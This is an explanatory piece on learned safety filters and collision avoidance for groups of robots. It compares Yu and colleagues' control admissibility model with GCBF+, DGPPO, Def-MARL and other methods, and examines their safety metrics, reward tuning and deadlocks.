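The finished system is a safety filter. A policy that imitates the best recorded runs proposes an action, and two networks score it. If the lower score is at least 0.99, the robot takes that action. Otherwise, it takes the one of ten candidate actions with the lowest predicted cost, so the fallback still relies on a sum of future costs.

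On eight simulated tasks, Wang and Zhang compared this with always taking the candidate with the lowest predicted cost. The cautious version earned much less reward than the full system and still had higher safety costs. The imitating policy alone earned the most reward, but its safety costs came close to the limit.

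## What has the admissible-action approach been shown to do?

Yu and colleagues tested their control admissibility model (CAM) on four kinds of simulated robot. They trained it with two or three robots at a time, then used it in groups of up to 512 without further training.

### From three robots to 512

| Robot | What it controls | Robots in training | Robots in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm with five joints | speed of each joint | 2 | 2 to 4 |
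| Car at constant speed | steering | 3 | 1 to 512 |
| Car with variable speed | steering and acceleration | 3 | 1 to 512 |
| Drone | acceleration and three rotation rates | 3 | 1 to 512 |

Yu and colleagues compared the CAM with two other methods, DDPG and MACBF, and averaged each result over 100 random test cases. DDPG is the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that failed to cross a square in an earlier example. MACBF trains a controller and a barrier function together, and needs a reference controller and a model of the robot's motion. Both methods used graph neural networks, as the CAM does, and received the same inputs.

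The CAM's safety rate stayed near 100% for every kind of robot, dropping slightly for 512 drones. The other two methods became much less safe when conditions differed from training. The average reward fell for all three methods in most settings as the number of robots grew, because the robots spent longer avoiding each other and more of them ran out of time.

The increase from 3 cars in training to 512 in testing came mostly with a larger map, not more crowding. Training used a 3-by-3 map and testing a 32-by-32 map, so the density rose only from one car per three square units to one per two. Each test map also held 1,024 objects in total, so every extra car replaced an obstacle. The tests still went beyond the training conditions, because each car had more neighbors to take into account. A car considers everything within 1.5 units, which at the test density includes about 3.5 other cars on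 average, compared with at most two in training.

A separate test varied only the number of obstacles, from 0 to 20 on a 4-by-4 map. The CAM's safety rate again stayed near 100% for cars and drones. MACBF's safety rate for drones was close to 99% with no obstacles and around 90% with five.

### What a 99% safety rate means

The safety rate is the share of time steps without a collision, so it can be much higher than the share of trips without a collision. If steps were independent, a safety rate of 99% would mean that only about 37% of 100-step trips were collision-free.

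A safety rate of 99% can't be converted into a share of collision-free trips, because that share depends on how the steps in collision are distributed. If trips last 100 steps, every trip could contain one step in collision, or one robot in a hundred could spend its whole trip in collision while the rest had none. Real collisions cluster, and if each lasted ten steps, about 90% of trips could be collision-free.

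The average reward doesn't show how often the agent collides either, because it combines goals, steps and collisions into one number. A 50-step trip without a collision and a 20-step trip with three steps in collision both score 5.

### A new goal without retraining

In a chasing game, each of 64 robots had to follow another robot without hitting anything. Yu and colleagues reused the CAMs from the navigation task and set each robot's goal to its target's current position at every step. They ran the game with and without *decomposition*, which splits a crowd into small groups and keeps each action's lowest score.

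| Result | With decomposition | Without decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rate, cars | 0.99 ± 0.00 | 0.90 ± 0.03 |
| Reward, cars | 3.10 ± 1.20 | −19.98 ± 7.08 |
| Safety rate, drones | 0.989 ± 0.005 | 0.988 ± 0.008 |
| Reward, drones | 6.84 ± 1.12 | 6.54 ± 2.15 |

Decomposition cut the time cars spent in collision from 10% to 1% but made almost no difference for drones. Yu and colleagues explain that drones have a third dimension to spread out in, so their surroundings were more like those in training.

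The rewards in this table are hard to interpret. According to the paper's appendix, a robot earns reward for each step that brings it closer to its target and loses nothing for falling back. The total of these rewards can't be negative, so the −19.98 must include something else, perhaps a collision penalty. A robot could also earn reward by repeatedly falling back and catching up, which is the same flaw as in the reward for the circling bicycle. The robots weren't trained on this reward, so they didn't learn to exploit it, but it may still overstate how well they followed their targets.

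### At the edge of the admissible set

A robot that always picks an admissible action should always have another one available at the next step. Yu and colleagues checked this property, called forward invariance, in two tasks with a single robot. In one simple task, they examined the boundary states, where the CAM accepted some actions and rejected others. In about 0.9% of these, even the highest-scoring action led to a state where the CAM rejected every action. The robot's own path avoided such states. The CAM learns only from states the robot has visited, so it can be wrong elsewhere.

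The other task used a car with limited acceleration, which had to react early to avoid a crash. In about 40 runs, it always reached the goal without a collision. About 0.4% of its steps took it out of the admissible region, and in another 1% the CAM rejected every action. The car recovered every time, so a collision was still avoidable in those states and the CAM must have been too cautious.

Choosing an action took at most about 4.3 milliseconds per robot on a desktop computer with a graphics card. A drone in these tests acts every tenth of a second, so the method is fast enough if the drone can carry similar hardware. Yu and colleagues left tests on real robots to future work.

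### How much reward engineering remains?

Yu and colleagues claim that their method eliminates the reward engineering needed to balance collision avoidance against reaching the goal. It does remove the need to decide how many metres of progress a collision is worth, but the designer still has many other decisions to make.

The designer writes the preference function, defines the danger region and chooses the margins in the training loss. For arms and cars, the preference function relies on a model of the robot's motion. For drones, it relies on a ready-made *linear-quadratic regulator*, a controller that engineers design by minimising a weighted sum of errors and control effort. The margin for inadmissible actions was 0.02 for cars and 0.1 for arms and drones.

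The admissible-action approach lets the designer choose the danger region and the preference function separately. The danger region depends on the robot's size and the preference function depends on the goal, so neither has to change when the room gets more crowded, whereas a collision penalty may, as the three rooms showed. One exception is a danger region enlarged for extra clearance, since this also closes narrow gaps that the robot may need.

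Yu and colleagues report no search over reward weights for DDPG, so their experiments don't show how the admissible-action approach compares with a well-tuned reward. Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) ran such a search in *GCBF+* for a stronger baseline, InforMARL, a reinforcement-learning method for groups of robots. InforMARL worked well with a collision weight between 1 and 10. Smaller weights led to more collisions, and with larger ones fewer robots reached their goals.

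So a tuned weight can work over a tenfold range in one environment. But Zhang and colleagues used quite different weights for InforMARL across their simulated robots:

| Robot | Weight on following a goal-seeking controller | Weight on collisions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point that sets its velocity | 0.1 | 5 | 50 |
| Point that sets its acceleration, no obstacles | 0.1 | 2 | 20 |
| The same point among obstacles | 0.1 | 5 | 50 |
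| Car | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Simplified drone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Detailed drone | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |

This supports the complaint that reward weights depend on the environment. It doesn't prove that one set of weights would have failed, because the published search covered only one weight and one kind of robot.

### Robots that get stuck

A preference function that evaluates only the next step can trap a robot. Suppose a small robot has driven into a U-shaped obstacle. The back wall is 3 metres from the opening, each side wall is 2 metres from the centre line, and the goal is 2 metres beyond the back wall. The robot is on the centre line, half a metre from the back wall, and can move half a metre at a time or stay still.

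| Action | Admissible? | Straight-line distance to the goal afterwards | Shortest route around the wall afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | no | – | – |
| Stay | yes | 2.50 m | 9.03 m |
| Sideways | yes | 2.55 m | 8.74 m |
| Back | yes | 3.00 m | 8.66 m |

If the preference function uses straight-line distance, the robot stays in the dead end for ever, with a safety rate of 100%. To escape, it would have to go as far as 5.4 metres from the goal on the way round, and the first step in that direction always ranks below staying. A preference function based on the shortest route would make the robot back out, but calculating that route requires a map. The cars and drones were trained and tested among scattered round obstacles, which seldom form dead ends, so their results provide little evidence of how the approach handles them.

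A map doesn't help when another robot is blocking the way. Two robots that meet in a narrow corridor can both stop safely and then wait forever, because each ranks backing up below standing still.

Yu and colleagues also examined the collisions among 512 drones. For several steps before each collision, the CAM's scores were all negative, meaning that it rated none of the sampled actions as safe. The other drones may have already boxed the drone in, or its search may have missed a safe action. The drone scores only 2,000 random actions, which for four controls is equivalent to a grid with fewer than seven values per control. If 0.1% of all possible actions were safe, the sample would miss all of them about 14% of the time, and if only 0.01% were safe, 82% of the time. Better coordination would help a drone that is boxed in, while a better search might be enough for one that missed a safe action.

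### Combining tasks instead of actions

Reinforcement-learning researchers have also used the minimum to combine ordinary value functions. For example, an agent learns separately to collect a sphere and to collect a blue object. The minimum of the two value functions then guides it to a blue sphere, and the maximum guides it to anything that is blue or a sphere. Earlier methods of this kind accounted only for where the agent ended up. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2023) added penalties for what the agent passes through on the way.

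Leahy and colleagues arrange their penalties in a hierarchy, in which each level is $C_p$ times as large as the one below. With $C_p = 100$ and a penalty of 0.1 for an ordinary step, entering an undesirable region carries a penalty of 10 and entering a forbidden one carries a penalty of 1,000. If actions have predictable results, $C_p$ is the number of extra steps the agent will take to avoid an undesirable region. They prove that the hierarchy produces the intended priorities if $C_p$ is at least as large as the number of steps in the longest detour the map can require. The designer can therefore calculate $C_p$ instead of tuning it, but a larger map may need a larger value.

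With continuous actions, Leahy and colleagues' method compares the best action for each task and takes one of them. Suppose one task favours swerving left and the other swerving right, but only braking is acceptable for both. The method can't choose braking, but a robot with two CAMs could, because it checks many actions against both CAMs. Leahy and colleagues demonstrated their method in two grid worlds and a physics simulator. The penalties made training harder, so the researchers introduced them only after the agent had learned to reach its goals.

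### Barrier functions for crowds

*GCBF+* comes closest to CAM in purpose. It trains a controller together with a *graph control barrier function*, which scores the situation of a robot and its neighbours. As with CAM's drones, a ready-made controller steers towards the goal and ignores collisions. During training, the program finds the command that satisfies the barrier condition and is closest to the ready-made controller's command, and the new controller learns to imitate it. Once trained, the new controller produces one command directly, without searching through samples.

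An earlier version of *GCBF+*, *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023), handled safety and the goal hierarchically by switching between a goal-seeking controller and a safety controller, which sometimes led to deadlocks. With the most complex robots, it succeeded less than 10% of the time, compared with over 55% for *GCBF+*.

Zhang and colleagues object that a CAM's admissible set isn't guaranteed to contain any actions. They prove that a valid graph barrier function keeps any number of robots safe. But the proof doesn't show that training will produce a valid function, and they say that verifying a neural network's validity is difficult, if not impossible.

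*GCBF+* also labels its training data more cautiously than a CAM, which labels every recorded action as admissible or inadmissible. *GCBF+* usually labels a state safe only if the robot stays out of collision for the next 32 steps under its current controller, and unsafe only if the robot is already in collision. It leaves all other states unlabelled. Looking only 4 steps ahead lowered the safety rate.

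*GCBF+* trained with 8 robots and ran with up to 1,024. Its safety rate is the share of robots that never collide during a run of 4,096 steps. A robot that collides for a single step counts as unsafe, but it would still score 99.98% under Yu and colleagues' measure. Zhang and colleagues report a safety rate of over 80% for more than 1,000 robots, which therefore isn't necessarily worse than the CAM's 99%. They didn't test the two methods against each other.

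In one set of tests, the map stayed the same size while the number of robots increased from 8 to 1,024. *GCBF+* had the best safety rate in the densest crowds, but fewer of its robots reached their goals because more got stuck. With InforMARL, nearly all the robots reached their goals, but many more collided. Safety and progress therefore still conflict in a dense crowd, even though no reward weight controls the trade-off.

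*GCBF+* still has a weight in its training loss that balances imitation of the safe command against the barrier conditions. Zhang and colleagues used values from 0.00001 to 0.001 for different robots. They argue that the exact value matters little because the command the controller imitates is already safe.

*GCBF+* also reports tests on real Crazyflie drones, which are small quadcopters. Six drones swapped places across a circle in 32 trials without a collision, and succeeded in all eight trials with large obstacles. The drones also avoided an obstacle that a person moved at random, and landed on moving ground robots. A laptop calculated the drones' commands, and their obstacle sensors were simulated from their known positions.

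### Learning without a ready-made controller

Both CAM and *GCBF+* need someone to supply a way of reaching the goal. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) introduced DGPPO, which removes this requirement. It learns the task by trial and error from a cost function and doesn't need a model of how the robots move.

Let $V(o)$ be the worst safety violation that a robot with observation $o$ can expect under its current policy. It is negative if the robot will stay safe. If $o'$ is the next observation, the algorithm calculates

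$$C = \max\{0,\ V(o') - V(o) + \alpha V(o)\}, \qquad \tilde A = \begin{cases} A & \text{if } C = 0\\ \nu\, C & \text{if } C > 0\end{cases}$$

where $A$ estimates how much the action raises the cost of the task. Training makes actions with a high $\tilde A$ less likely. With $\alpha = 0.3$, a robot at $V(o) = -1$ may move to $-0.7$ at most. As long as it respects this limit, only the task counts. If it goes further, only the violation counts.

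The results still depend on the weight $\nu$. Keeping it at 1 made the robots less safe, and keeping it at 4 or 8 slowed their progress on the task, so Zhang and colleagues start at 1 and double it twice during training. The same schedule worked in all seven simulated environments, with safety rates close to 100%, whereas methods with a fixed collision penalty or a Lagrange multiplier did well in some environments and badly in others. The tests used only three to seven robots. DGPPO also needs twice as much experience for each update, because it runs both a randomised and a deterministic version of the policy.

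Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, use a budget instead, like the one in So and colleagues' reach-avoid method. Their algorithm, Def-MARL, looks for the smallest budget $z$ that satisfies

$$\min_\pi \max\{h(\pi),\ J(\pi)-z\} \le 0$$

where $h$ is the worst safety violation and $J$ is the total cost. Here each robot searches for its own budget, the smallest that it predicts to be safe.

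The admissible-action approach avoids a problem with Lagrange multipliers when the limit on violations is zero. Any violation raises the multiplier and nothing can lower it, so it can grow until training becomes unstable. Fixed penalties also caused problems in a task where three robots had to pass through a corridor and cover three goals. A small penalty led to a policy that left one robot behind, and a large one led the robots to ignore the goals.

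Def-MARL has a setting for caution as well, the buffer $\xi$, which makes up for errors in the network's safety predictions. In a task where three robots had to form a line, it had this effect:

| Buffer | Robots safe for the whole run | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4% | 0.102 |
| 0.2 | 96.5% | 0.108 |
| 0.4 | 98.6% | 0.117 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.127 |

The designer therefore still chooses between safety and cost, but a buffer of 0.4 worked in all the simulated tasks. A policy trained with 8 robots kept 99.5% of 512 robots safe for the whole run. Zhang and colleagues kept the density the same, so this test shows that the policy works in a larger group but not whether it works in a denser one.

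The Def-MARL paper then tests three real drones in a narrow corridor, from 16 starting arrangements. Def-MARL succeeded every time. A planner that controlled all three drones together never succeeded, because it sent only the nearest one towards the goals. When each drone planned for itself, the success rate was 62.5%. The drones with Def-MARL had learned to go through one at a time, a kind of coordination that a greedy preference function can't provide. Def-MARL also got seven drones through the corridor. The hardware tests included no other learning method, and neither the DGPPO paper nor the Def-MARL paper compares its method with a CAM.

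### Learning a filter with fewer crashes

A CAM needs examples of crashes, which are expensive on a real robot. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* describes a safety filter that learns from simulated crashes instead. The algorithm trains several models of the robot's motion on some initial data, and treats their predictions as unreliable where they disagree. It then trains the filter entirely inside these models to avoid both failures and unreliable predictions. With the filter on, the real robot can collect more data, which improves the models so that the next filter can allow more actions.

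The filter separates allowed actions from forbidden ones with a single straight cut. For each state, it outputs a vector $u$ with a length between 0 and 1, and allows an action $a$ if

$$w^\top a \ge b, \qquad w = \frac{u}{\|u\|_2}, \qquad b = (2\|u\|_2 - 1)\,\|w\|_1$$

The direction of $u$ sets the angle of the boundary between allowed and forbidden actions, and its length sets how much the filter forbids. Suppose a robot has two controls, each between −1 and 1. If $u = (0.5, 0)$, the first control must be at least 0, which allows half of all actions. If $u = (0.9, 0)$, it must be at least 0.8, which allows only a tenth.

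This is much easier to learn than a set of any shape, but it can rule out good options. If a robot could safely swerve hard left or right around a post but not drive straight on, the filter would have to forbid one of the swerves, while a CAM could allow both. The training objective also includes a coefficient that rewards the filter for forbidding fewer actions, so the designer still has to balance caution against freedom of action.

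The paper reports at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than established safe methods, with equal or better performance on the task. The tests used a simulated two-legged walker and a cart that balances a pole while moving to a goal. Both involve a single robot. In a crowd, the models would also have to predict what the other robots do.
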